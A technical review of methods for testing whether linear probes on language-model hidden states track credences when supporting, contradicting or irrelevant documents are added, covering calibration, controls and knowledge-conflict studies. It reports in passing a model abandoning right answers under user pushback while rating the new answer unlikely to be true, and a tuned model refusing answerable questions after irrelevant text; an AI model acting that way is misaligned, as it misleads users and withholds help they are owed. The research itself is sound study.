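The probe's total, also called the logit, is the log odds of its output, but its scale partly depends on how the researcher built the probe. A fall of 2.20 in the logit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/9.

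With a mass-mean probe, the gap between the average true and average false totals equals the squared length of w, which depends on the units of the hidden states. CCR fixes the length of w at 1 for convenience. Logistic regression fits probabilities, but simple facts are often perfectly separable, in which case larger weights always improve the fit. A penalty then limits the size of the weights, and the researcher chooses its strength.

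A standard remedy is Platt scaling. The researcher takes the raw total s for a fresh set of labelled statements with no documents, and fits two numbers, a and c:

p = σ(a·s + c)

The researcher then freezes a and c along with the probe. The shift in log odds after a document is a(s′ − s), since c cancels. If an overconfident probe has a = 0.5, a raw fall of 4.40 corresponds to a corrected fall of 2.20. Without the correction, the researcher would infer a likelihood ratio of 1/81 instead of 1/9. The calibration statements should include some hard ones, because statements that all score near 0 or 1 provide little information about the scale in between.

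Schouten and colleagues rescaled their probes so that the outputs of each had the same variance on hypotheses without premises. This makes the outputs comparable across probes but doesn't turn them into log odds.

A probe that is well calibrated without documents may not stay so once they are added. Bao and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt sometimes made a probe more accurate but worse calibrated, which they attributed to overconfidence. The researcher should therefore check calibration again with the documents present, but without adjusting a and c, since that would be another form of refitting.

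### How context changes the direction

Freezing the probe also assumes that the model still represents truth along the same direction once a document is present. Adarsh and colleagues tested a closely related assumption in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. They used fact-checking articles, film synopses, legal texts and passages written to agree or conflict with a model's memory.

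For each statement they wrote four prompts, telling the model to support or refute it, with or without context. They took the hidden state at the end of each prompt and subtracted the one leading to the false answer from the one leading to the true answer. This gave one "truth vector" with context, v(c), and one without, v(n). The angle between them is:

θ = arccos[ v(c)·v(n) / (‖v(c)‖ ‖v(n)‖) ]

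In all four models, the angle between the vectors was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, where probes for truth also work poorly. It then shrank, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that it either levelled off or grew again, and it never reached zero.

Passages that conflicted with memory produced consistently larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the angle for conflicting passages also kept growing in the later layers, possibly because signals from memory and context were still competing there.

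Adarsh and colleagues then replaced the relevant passages with five kinds of filler, from random characters to passages belonging to other statements. In the final layer, conflicting passages rotated Llama's vectors by 13 to 22 degrees more than the filler did, and Mistral's by 12 to 17 degrees more. Agreeing passages rotated Llama's vectors by between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than the filler did. In Qwen and SmolLM, relevant text mostly did not rotate the vectors more than filler did, but it usually made them longer, moving the true and false hidden states further apart. Legal texts were an exception even in the larger models, perhaps because they were hard to read.

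None of this shows that confidence changed. The angle correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False" in the output. The vector's length correlated more strongly in the middle layers for some datasets (0.6 to 0.8), but not consistently. An angle also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a statement moved towards true or false.

A further problem with calling these truth vectors is that swapping a statement's truth label reverses both of its vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged. For any one statement, θ therefore measures how context rotates the difference between being about to write "Yes" and being about to write "No", regardless of which is correct. The sample was also selective, because a statement counted only if the model followed all four prompts. With conflicting passages present, Llama followed the instructions only 51% of the time.

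Still, a rotation of this kind could seriously mislead a frozen probe. In the simplest case, context turns the true–false difference through an angle θ without changing its length. The probe registers only the part that still lies along w, so its total shrinks by a factor of cos θ:

| Rotation | Share of the total that remains | A reading of 0.80 becomes | A reading of 0.20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
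| 0° | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a rotation lowers the reading from 0.80 to 0.67, the fall could easily be mistaken for a response to contradicting evidence. Longer vectors would offset some of the fall, but conflicting passages lengthened the vectors in Llama's final layer by only about 10%. Supporting documents are a good check, because they should raise a credence of 0.80, while a rotation would lower it. Testing false statements also helps, because a rotation would push their readings up towards 0.5.

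### Transfer to questions with passages

Bao and colleagues give some evidence that a probe trained without context can still work despite rotation. They trained probes on short statements without context, then applied them unchanged to Llama-3.1-8B as it read science questions with supporting passages, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and news articles with true or false summaries. The probes generalised to all three tasks, and usually did better when the prompt also included answer options or worked examples.

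*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a probe's success across conditions tests the representation itself, while high accuracy in one setting is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a model represents something linearly.

The two sets of results are compatible. A probe can sort right answers from wrong ones as long as some of the true–false difference still lies along the old direction. A 60-degree rotation could therefore halve the difference the probe measures and still let it rank answers well. A probe's direction is also an average over many statements, so if context rotates their vectors in different ways, much of the rotation may cancel out.

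But ranking statements well with a passage present doesn't show that a probe's readings move correctly when the passage is added. Bao and colleagues didn't compare readings of the same statement with and without its passage. In the question-answering tasks, the passages generally supported the true answer, so a probe that tracked truth would have scored about the same as one that tracked agreement with the passage.

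### Controls

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with fewer training examples than that can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. The document test should therefore at least use questions the probe was not trained on. Preferably, these questions should also differ from the training data in topic and wording, because a random split of near-identical sentences can put almost the same sentence in both the training and test sets.

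As a control, the researcher shuffles the training labels, refits the probe and repeats the whole document test. The refitted probe's AUROC on held-out questions should be about 0.5, and supporting and contradicting documents should not shift its output in systematically different directions. Repeating this many times gives the range of shifts that the procedure produces when the labels carry no information, which can be compared with the shift from the probe trained on the true labels.

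Bao and colleagues used a related control, replacing the model's weights with random numbers. On statements about animals, their probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights, so the probes weren't creating the distinction by themselves. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell probable from improbable text. On some datasets where probable statements tended to be false, this probe did worse than chance at identifying true statements, which is evidence that their truth probes detected more than how probable a statement was.

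An output-probability baseline shows whether the probe detects anything in the hidden state beyond what the model was about to write. Schouten and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the next words "correct" and "incorrect" to add up to 1, so that 0.3 and 0.1 became 0.75 and 0.25. The researcher should calibrate this baseline on bare statements, as with the probe, and run it with every document. If the two move together, the probe may be measuring little more than the probability of the next word. If the probe falls while the output probability stays high, the document has changed the hidden state in a way that the model's answer doesn't show.

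## Preparing supporting, contradicting and irrelevant documents

Before writing any documents, the researcher has to find out what the model has memorized and how firmly, because a document can contradict a model's memory only if the model has one. In *Memory vs. Context?*, small models almost never named a book's real author when the prompt credited the book to someone else. But GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, an older open family, never named the real author without the false statement either, so the prompt had no memory to override in those models.

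### Screening for memory

The simplest way to check that a model's memory is firm is to ask each question closed-book many times and keep those that always get the same answer. Wrong answers count too, because a model that always credits *Fight Club* to the wrong director has a memory that a correct article would contradict. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, kept wrong answers but discarded cases where the model said it didn't know. They also asked each model for a paragraph of background supporting its answer, then placed that paragraph before the same question. If the answer changed, they concluded that the memory wasn't firm and dropped the question. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, Llama2-70B changed 2.3% of its answers and Vicuna-33B changed 16.6%.

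The wording of the question also affects whether a model answers from memory. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time in a question-and-answer format, but 95% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country). In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted an answer as remembered only if the model gave it under every paraphrase and also rejected the contradictory alternative. This partly guards against models' tendency to agree with whatever the user asserts.

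Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. They concluded that repetition measures only surface confidence. That may be too harsh, since a rational reader can also change their mind when several apparently independent people disagree with them. Giving the same answer 30 times also doesn't show that a model would always give it, because a model that gives an answer 90.5% of the time will still produce it 30 times in a row about one time in twenty.

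Xu and colleagues' alternative is to test neighbouring facts, such as prerequisites and implications of the original fact. Their score is:

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of correct answers to the original question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. If a model always answers the original question correctly and gets its four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% of the time, the score is 0.71. The score is zero if the model never gets one of the neighbours right, even if the cause is a badly written question.

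A single item of misleading discussion between other agents made Qwen2.5-32B less accurate on questions it had always answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 16% on the third or so of these questions with the highest neighbour-consistency scores, and by 26% on a similar share with the lowest. The other three models showed similar gaps. Neighbour consistency is therefore a useful rough measure of how strong the prior is, though it doesn't give a numerical value for the credence.

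Augenstein reports that models were *harder* to persuade about facts that change over time or are disputed, and that these properties predicted resistance to context better than popularity did. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that popularity mattered for mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, while the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry made no difference. Stable facts suit the document test better than changing ones, since an article naming a different champion may only be describing a different year.

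### Making a contradicting document

Entity substitution is the oldest of the common methods. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage containing the answer to a question and replaced every mention of that answer with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. The rest of the text stays the same, so the two versions can be compared directly. Human judges found the new name grammatical in 84% of passages, compared with 98% for the original name.

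The drawback is that the rest of the passage still fits the original answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. when given a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. The closed models they tested, including GPT-4, were especially likely to keep their remembered answers after such edits, and larger open models kept them more often than smaller ones from the same family.

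Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write a new passage arguing for the false answer. When GPT-4 saw two such passages and nothing else, it kept its remembered answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it chose either that answer or the false one. The odds calculation helps explain the difference. A passage that puts the Washington Monument in London through entity substitution looks like a corrupted text, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, as with a suspected hoax. A small shift after entity substitution is therefore weak evidence against a probe reading a credence.

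Generated passages have their own confounds, since they are often longer and contain invented corroboration. One of Xie and colleagues' passages makes the town of Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's website. In their experiments, the model under test wrote the supporting passages and ChatGPT wrote the contradicting ones, so the two kinds may also differ in style. It is better for one writer to produce both from the same outline, changing only the answer and whatever has to change with it.

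A contradicting passage's plausibility matters separately from its fluency. Sun and colleagues use the example of a model that attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder from an asteroid impact. A plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right by that standard 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. A credence should also fall further after a plausible contradiction than after an implausible one, so the researcher can test whether decoded confidence follows the same order.

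Real passages avoid the artificiality of both methods, but they vary in length, source and clarity, and often mention both answers. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work with real documents, where models kept their original answer more often if the text mentioned it even in passing. The researcher should therefore record which answers each passage mentions.

### The number and order of documents

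Models tend to side with the majority of the documents. Xie and colleagues measured how often a model kept its remembered answer, as a share of the cases where it chose either that answer or the documents' alternative. For GPT-4 on PopQA:

| Passages supporting memory | Passages contradicting it | Remembered answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4% |
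| 2 | 1 | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% |

Going from one passage per side to two raised the share from 65.4% to 75.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it could be something milder, because evenly matched evidence should leave a reader with their prior, and GPT-4's prior favoured the remembered answer. The extra passages also aren't quite evenly matched, since some of the supporting ones came from Wikipedia or human writers, while a model wrote the contradicting ones.

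*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar pattern for systems that read many passages at once. When a quarter of the passages contained the substituted answer, the system gave that answer 9.5% of the time. The rate rose to 27.5% with half the passages altered, 48.8% with three quarters and 68.1% with all of them.

Repetition and order can also affect a model's answer, though they have little to do with evidence. In *Memory vs. Context?*, writing a false sentence twice instead of once was enough to make Pythia models of every size adopt it 85–97% of the time, although a copy should add almost nothing to a credence. Order can matter just as much. Given one supporting and one contradicting passage, Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second, while order hardly affected GPT-4.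 The researcher should therefore use separately worded reports instead of copies, and run every set of documents in more than one order.

### Irrelevant documents

Irrelevant text is hard to prepare because it can change what a model does. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested Gemma3-27B on trivia questions that it could answer without help. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model documents found by a search.) When they added a document retrieved for a different question to the prompt, the instruction-tuned model, which has extra training to follow instructions, declined to answer 97.6% of the time and was right only 1.7% of the time. The base model, without this training, was still right 89.4% of the time.

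The tuned model presumably still had the knowledge, but it had learned to refuse when a document didn't help. A correctness probe's output could reasonably fall sharply then, which is another reason to measure confidence on a fixed statement. The researcher should also run the base model if one is available.

A passage's length can affect a model's answers even when its content is irrelevant. In an experiment in *Memory vs. Context?*, placing 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question raised the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. When the plant-cell text came before the false statement instead, the share was only 41%. Results in other model families were inconsistent, ranging from a rise of 23 percentage points to a fall of 39 when the text came after the statement. A neutral passage therefore needs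 to match the contradicting document in length and position.

No single control matches a contradicting article in everything except its claim, so the researcher needs several. For an article crediting *Fight Club* to somebody else, these could be:

| Control text | What it has in common with the contradicting article | What explains any remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same article crediting Fincher | Nearly everything except the name | Which director the article credits |
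| True facts about the rival director | The rival's name and the subject of film | The claim about *Fight Club* |
| An article about *Fight Club* that names no director | Topic, length and style | The claim, or the mention of a rival |
| Fluent prose on an unrelated subject | Length and fluency | The topic, the names or the claim |
| The contradicting article with its words shuffled | Vocabulary and length | The claim, or the loss of fluency |

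Xu and colleagues used the method in the second row. They followed questions about one person with true statements about a similar person, such as Leibniz instead of Newton. These statements mislead without contradicting anything. Yeh and Li's equivalent was a "distracting" document, which resembles the question but doesn't support the answer. On trivia questions that were easy for the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B, distracting documents cut accuracy to 8.5%, so a same-topic control can be as disruptive as unrelated text.

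Shuffled text is most informative when it lowers the probe's reading as much as the original article does, because then the probe is reacting to vocabulary. If the shuffled text has no effect, the model may have treated it as noise. The shuffling has to break up sentences, because moving whole sentences around leaves their claims intact.

A final check replaces a name with another name for the same thing. Longpre and colleagues, for example, replaced "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". This doesn't change the facts, but their model, a version of T5 trained to answer questions from passages, gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. If a probe's reading falls after such an edit, the probe is responding to the change in wording.

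### When the context wins

Recent models nearly always follow a single contradicting sentence. Jeripity Venkata put one before each of 450 PopQA questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The subject's popularity made little difference, except for Llama 4 Maverick.

The models followed the sentence less often when they had already answered in an earlier turn of the conversation. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Popularity now affected the result, with Claude following the sentence for 95% of the most obscure subjects but 72% of the best known. Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to the conversation's structure, but the later turn also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may account for some of the change.

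Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the document every time when told to answer only from it. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, which is a reason to trust it slightly less but can hardly justify lowering a credence by 94 percentage points. In these experiments, a model's answer mostly reflects which source the user asked it to use. For the document test, the instructions should stay the same in every condition and shouldn't tell the model which source to prefer.

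### Decoding the presence of a conflict

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for signs of these conflicts inside Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and its value at a given layer and token is the hidden state. The researchers gave each model questions with a passage that either agreed or conflicted with its closed-book answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict which kind of passage the model had been given from the hidden state just before the answer.

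In the early layers of Llama3-8B, the probe did no better than guessing. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14, then fell slightly. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern. A second probe, applied only to prompts with conflicting passages, predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer or the remembered one. It performed best at layers 16 and 17. Zhao and colleagues take this later peak as evidence that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source.

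In the first experiment, the label was which passage the prompt contained. The main dataset used entity substitution, so the probe could have learned to detect a name that doesn't fit its surroundings. The pattern also appeared in Llama2-7B on Xie and colleagues' dataset, where the contradicting passages are fluent. That makes this explanation less likely, though differences in writing style might have helped the probe there. A useful control would be to run the probe on substituted passages about facts the model doesn't know. If it classifies them as conflicts just as often, it is detecting the editing rather than a clash with memory.

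*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes conflicts that exist in a model's inputs from conflicts that affect its reasoning at a given moment, which Zhao and colleagues' labels don't do. The paper therefore trains a probe on individual tokens as the model writes, labelling each as showing no conflict or one of three kinds. Tokens that show a conflict are rare, so the training gives them extra weight. Otherwise the probe could do well by always predicting no conflict.

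### Why a detected conflict isn't a lowered confidence

A conflict probe can be 90% accurate whether the model's confidence in its remembered answer falls sharply, falls slightly or doesn't change. Similarly, someone who reads that the capital of France is London will notice the conflict because they are confident that it is Paris, and they may be just as confident afterwards.

Predicting which source the answer will follow doesn't show whether decoded confidence moves as a credence would, either. When the instructions changed, Llama 4 Maverick went from following the document every time to following it half the time. A good source probe should predict both results, even though the evidence about who directed the film was almost the same both times.

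The size of the change in a hidden state is also a poor guide. Yeh and Li compared hidden states at the end of prompts with and without documents in Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Random documents changed the final-layer states most, and large changes coincided with refusals. Relevant documents changed the states little. Yeh and Li infer that relevant documents mostly confirm information already stored in the model, and that the later layers rely increasingly on this stored information.

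They defined hard questions as those the model got wrong without documents, and the hidden states moved little on these too. Yet with a relevant document, the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B answered 65% of the hard trivia questions correctly, so a small movement was evidently enough to change many answers. The large movements may mostly reflect the difference between preparing to answer and preparing to refuse.

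For a linear probe, only movement along its own direction counts. If a document moves the hidden state by Δh, then the log odds change by:

w·Δh = ‖w‖ ‖Δh‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the movement and the probe's direction. Suppose w has length 1. A movement of length 20 at right angles to w leaves the reading unchanged, while a movement of length 2.2 directly against it is enough to take a reading of 0.80 down to 0.31. Conflicting passages can also rotate the truth direction itself, as Adarsh and colleagues found, so even movement along w needs the checks described earlier.

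Longpre and colleagues came closer to measuring confidence. They compared the probabilities their model gave its answers for the original passage and for the substituted one. Confidence was lower after substitution in about 74% of cases that resembled the training data. But in many of these cases the model gave a different answer for each passage, so the comparison doesn't show how its confidence in the remembered answer changed.

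The cases where the model kept its original answer are more useful, because both probabilities then concern the same answer. Confidence was lower with the substituted passage in 62–76% of these cases, depending on the dataset, compared with about 50% expected by chance. But the original passage supported the answer, so losing that support could explain the fall without any effect from the contradiction. The confidence measure was also an output probability from a model that Longpre and colleagues had trained to rely on passages.

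### A measurement that would connect them

The missing measurement is the decoded confidence in the remembered answer, with and without the contradiction. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a suitable kind of probe. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of a question followed by a named answer, so the researcher can still measure confidence in "David Fincher" after the model has switched to somebody else. Its training data pairs every question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, which is taken from the model's own mistakes where possible. Because of this pairing, the probe can't succeed by learning which questions are easy.

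The researcher would fit and calibrate such a probe without documents, freeze it, and compute for each question:

D = s(remembered answer, contradicting document) − s(remembered answer, neutral document)

where s is the calibrated log odds. Subtracting the neutral reading removes the general effect of adding text. A conflict probe and a source probe, run on the same prompts, would then show how D relates to what they detect. If the conflict probe's output is high and D is close to zero, the model has registered the contradiction without losing confidence. If D is strongly negative but the model still gives its remembered answer, its confidence has fallen without changing what it says.

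D could still fall because the confidence probe picks up the conflict signal. One check is the earlier comparison of good and poor sources. Another is to contradict a different fact that the model knows. An article placing Paris in Canada should set off a conflict probe but should not change the model's confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

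## Testing probes that predict whether the model's answer is correct

The simplest correctness classifiers predict from the question whether the model will answer correctly, without scoring any particular answer. That makes them easy to train, but a document can change the classifier's output just by changing which answer the model gives.

### A classifier for "I know the answer"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the ideal output was about 0.67. The classifier read the last token of the question. None of the training questions came with a source document.

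They then asked a model with 52 billion parameters which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when they placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Articles also raised the average P(IK) across the trivia questions. Shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

Another experiment added hints to school maths problems. A good hint was a worked solution, a bad hint was one of the model's own solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and an irrelevant hint came from a different problem. Good hints gave a higher P(IK) than bad ones, and showing more of a good hint generally raised P(IK) further. Bad hints still partly misled the classifier, while irrelevant hints lowered P(IK). The classifier's training data covered trivia, story completion, arithmetic and code, but included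 no hints.

The question stayed the same in these results, so its difficulty can't explain them, but the difficulty of the whole prompt might, since a problem with its solution attached is easy for almost any reader. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects knowledge specific to one model by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B answered correctly, B's was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. So P(IK) carries some information about the particular model, but the gap of five to seven percentage points is small compared with the 60-point rise in the rodeo example. The test also used questions without documents, so it doesn't show whether the response to an article is specific to the model.

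The main limitation is that Kadavath and colleagues finetuned the whole model along with the classifier. The 18% and the 78% come from the same finetuned network, so comparing them is fair. But the training may have created the signal that the classifier reads, so the result can't show that the original model contained an estimate of its own success.

### A probe on an unchanged model

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports a similar experiment without finetuning. Its linear probes predict how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. To measure this, the researchers sample ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute:

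H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. If eight answers agree with each other and the other two agree on something else, it is 0.50.

The researchers trained a probe on Llama-2-7B with bare trivia questions, then added passages that contained the answers. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, shifted downwards. The model's average entropy also fell, from 1.84 to 0.50, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%. A linear probe on an unchanged model can therefore track the effect of documents even if its training prompts contained none.

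However, this probe predicts how much the model's answers agree, not whether they are true. A passage that made the model repeatedly give the same wrong answer should also lower the predicted entropy. The experiment couldn't show this because its passages supported the correct answers.

### What a rise in "I will answer correctly" means

It is right for P(IK) to rise when the answer appears in the text, because the model really is more likely to answer correctly. But this doesn't reveal the model's credence in any particular answer. Let q(a) be the chance that the model gives answer a, and c(a) its credence that a is correct. Its credence that it will answer correctly should then be:

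P(correct) = Σ q(a) × c(a)

Suppose the model answers the rodeo question with each of five states a fifth of the time and has a credence of 0.2 in each, so the sum is 0.2. After reading the article, it always answers Idaho and has a credence of 0.8 in that answer, so the sum is 0.8. An equally convincing article supporting Wyoming would have raised the sum by the same amount.

P(correct) can also stay the same when the credence in a particular answer falls sharply. Suppose the model always answers that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, with a credence of 0.8. After reading an article, it always names a different director, again with a credence of 0.8. P(correct) is 0.8 both times, although the credence in Fincher has fallen from 0.8 to at most 0.2.

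A classifier might also respond to documents by detecting that they contain an answer, without using credences. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models prompts with five documents each. They trained linear classifiers on the models' hidden states to predict whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question, insufficient, or in conflict. They replaced the real answers with made-up ones, so parametric memory could not help. The best classifiers were right 91% of the time, while one that used only word frequencies scored 36%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

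Models therefore represent whether the answer is in the text, and a linear probe can detect this. Training a correctness probe on bare questions wouldn't teach it this signal, but the probe's direction may partly overlap with it. If so, the probe's output would rise whenever a document offered an answer, right or wrong, which may be why bad hints raised P(IK) somewhat.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, worked out how confidence in the current answer should behave when that answer may change. They assume that the text is trustworthy and doesn't contradict itself:

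| Model's answer | What the text supports | Confidence in the current answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | That answer | Should rise |
| Stays the same | A different answer | Should fall |
| Changes | The new answer | Should be higher than it was for the old one |
| Changes | The old answer | Should be lower than it was for the old one |
| Stays the same | Neither, because it is unrelated | Should hardly change |

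Measures based on a model's outputs, such as disagreement between sampled answers, mostly failed in the second and fourth cases. On average, any added text made the models look more certain. For Mistral-7B on PopQA, one measure of disagreement fell from 0.48 to 0.05 when the researchers added an irrelevant document. An increase in confidence after a supporting document is therefore weak evidence that confidence moves as a credence would, unless the same measure also shows confidence falling when it should.

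### Separating the user's attitude from the answer supplied

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used short conversations to test a frozen correctness probe and three other signals of confidence. Tran separately varied whether the user's reply challenged the model's answer and whether it supplied another answer. The main experiment gave 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 119 correctly. The user then sent one of several replies, and the model answered again.

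The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Tran fitted it to first answers and froze it. The other signals were the confidence the model stated, the likelihood it gave to the words of its answer, and P(True), the probability it chose "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. The table shows how many answers changed and the average change in each signal:

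| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees, then asks again | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

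Most of the 15 losses in the last row come from the way Tran matched answers, because the first answers were already right under a looser check.

The supplied answer accounted for most of the effect. Stating the right answer without an objection still corrected 57 answers, and stating a wrong one the same way turned 77 correct answers wrong. An objection with no alternative answer corrected 12 and turned 71 wrong, so it led the model to change its answers without guiding it to the right ones. The same pattern appeared across models and datasets.

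The four signals often moved in different directions. Tran concludes that they can't all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. That seems right, but one of them might still track a credence. P(True) looks the most promising in this table, since it hardly moved when the user asked again and fell when the user contradicted the model. Where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85, so the model gave the user's answer but assigned it a low probability of being true. The switch may therefore reflect compliance rather than a change in credence.

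The probe's reading moved more in some groups of questions than it did on average. Among the 81 questions that the model got wrong both times, the reading rose by 0.38 after the user merely asked again. It rose by 0.64 when the model switched to a right answer the user had supplied, and fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a right answer.

A request to repeat an answer is hardly evidence that the answer is right. Neither is the repetition, because the first answer is still in the context and the model nearly always copies it. The likelihood ratio should be about 1, as with a pasted sentence, so a credence in those 81 wrong answers should have stayed about the same.

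### How far the rise replicates

Tran first measured these changes on the same questions used to fit the probe. On those questions, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly and with almost no calibration error, so its readings for wrong answers must have started close to 0 and could only rise. The rise on repeated wrong answers in all 24 combinations of model and dataset is therefore unsurprising.

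Tran later refitted the probe in five rounds, each time leaving out the questions to be scored. The average rise after the user asked again was then:

| Model | Rise on wrong answers that stayed wrong |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.20 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.07, not clearly different from zero |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.10 |
| Mistral-7B and Phi-4 | Negative |

The refitted probes could still rank first answers by correctness on unseen questions, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.85, so poor probe quality alone doesn't explain why they failed to show the rise. The rise seems to be real in Qwen2.5-7B, has some support in Llama-3-8B, and is mostly an effect of overfitting in the other models.

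Tran also fitted probes to shuffled labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, these probes showed almost no rise, but this control can't detect the overfitting problem, so the left-out questions are the better check. Shuffling gives some of the wrong answers a "right" label, so their readings start near 1 and can only fall, which cancels out the rises.

### Does the probe follow answer persistence?

Tran interprets the probe on Qwen2.5-7B as tracking "answer persistence", meaning that it follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. The rise on repeated wrong answers fits this interpretation well. The other two results are harder to explain this way, because the model didn't keep its answer in those cases.

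The probe reads the tokens of the current answer, so if the answer changes, its readings before and after the change are about different claims. A rise after a switch to the right answer satisfies Soudani and colleagues' third case, and a fall after a switch to a wrong answer satisfies their fourth. But a probe that just estimates whether the current answer is right would show both changes. The only result that counts against this explanation is the rise when the model repeats a wrong answer.

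A comparison within one condition is more informative. When the user supplied the right answer, 65 of the 81 wrong answers became right and 16 stayed wrong. The probe's reading started near 0 in both groups, so it had about the same room to rise. It rose by 0.64 for the answers that became right and by 0.27 for those that stayed wrong. If the probe measured persistence, its reading should have risen more for the answers that stayed wrong.

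Some of Tran's other checks also give weak evidence against persistence. When the user merely asked again, 14 of the 81 wrong answers changed to other wrong answers. The reading rose by 0.32 on these, compared with 0.40 where the answer stayed the same. If persistence meant attachment to an answer, a high reading should also predict which errors remain when the user supplies the right answer. It didn't in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-32B, where the AUROCs were 0.39, 0.49 and 0.62, none clearly different from chance. Tran doesn't report this figure for Qwen2.5-7B, where the case for persistence is strongest.

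It seems more likely that the probe estimates whether the current answer is right, and that its readings also drift upwards in the second turn. The average reading rose by 0.15 after the user asked again. The 81 repeated errors contributed about 0.155 to that average, so the other 119 readings must have stayed almost unchanged. Those readings had started near 1 and had no room to rise, but they should have fallen towards the middle if the signal had only weakened in the second turn.

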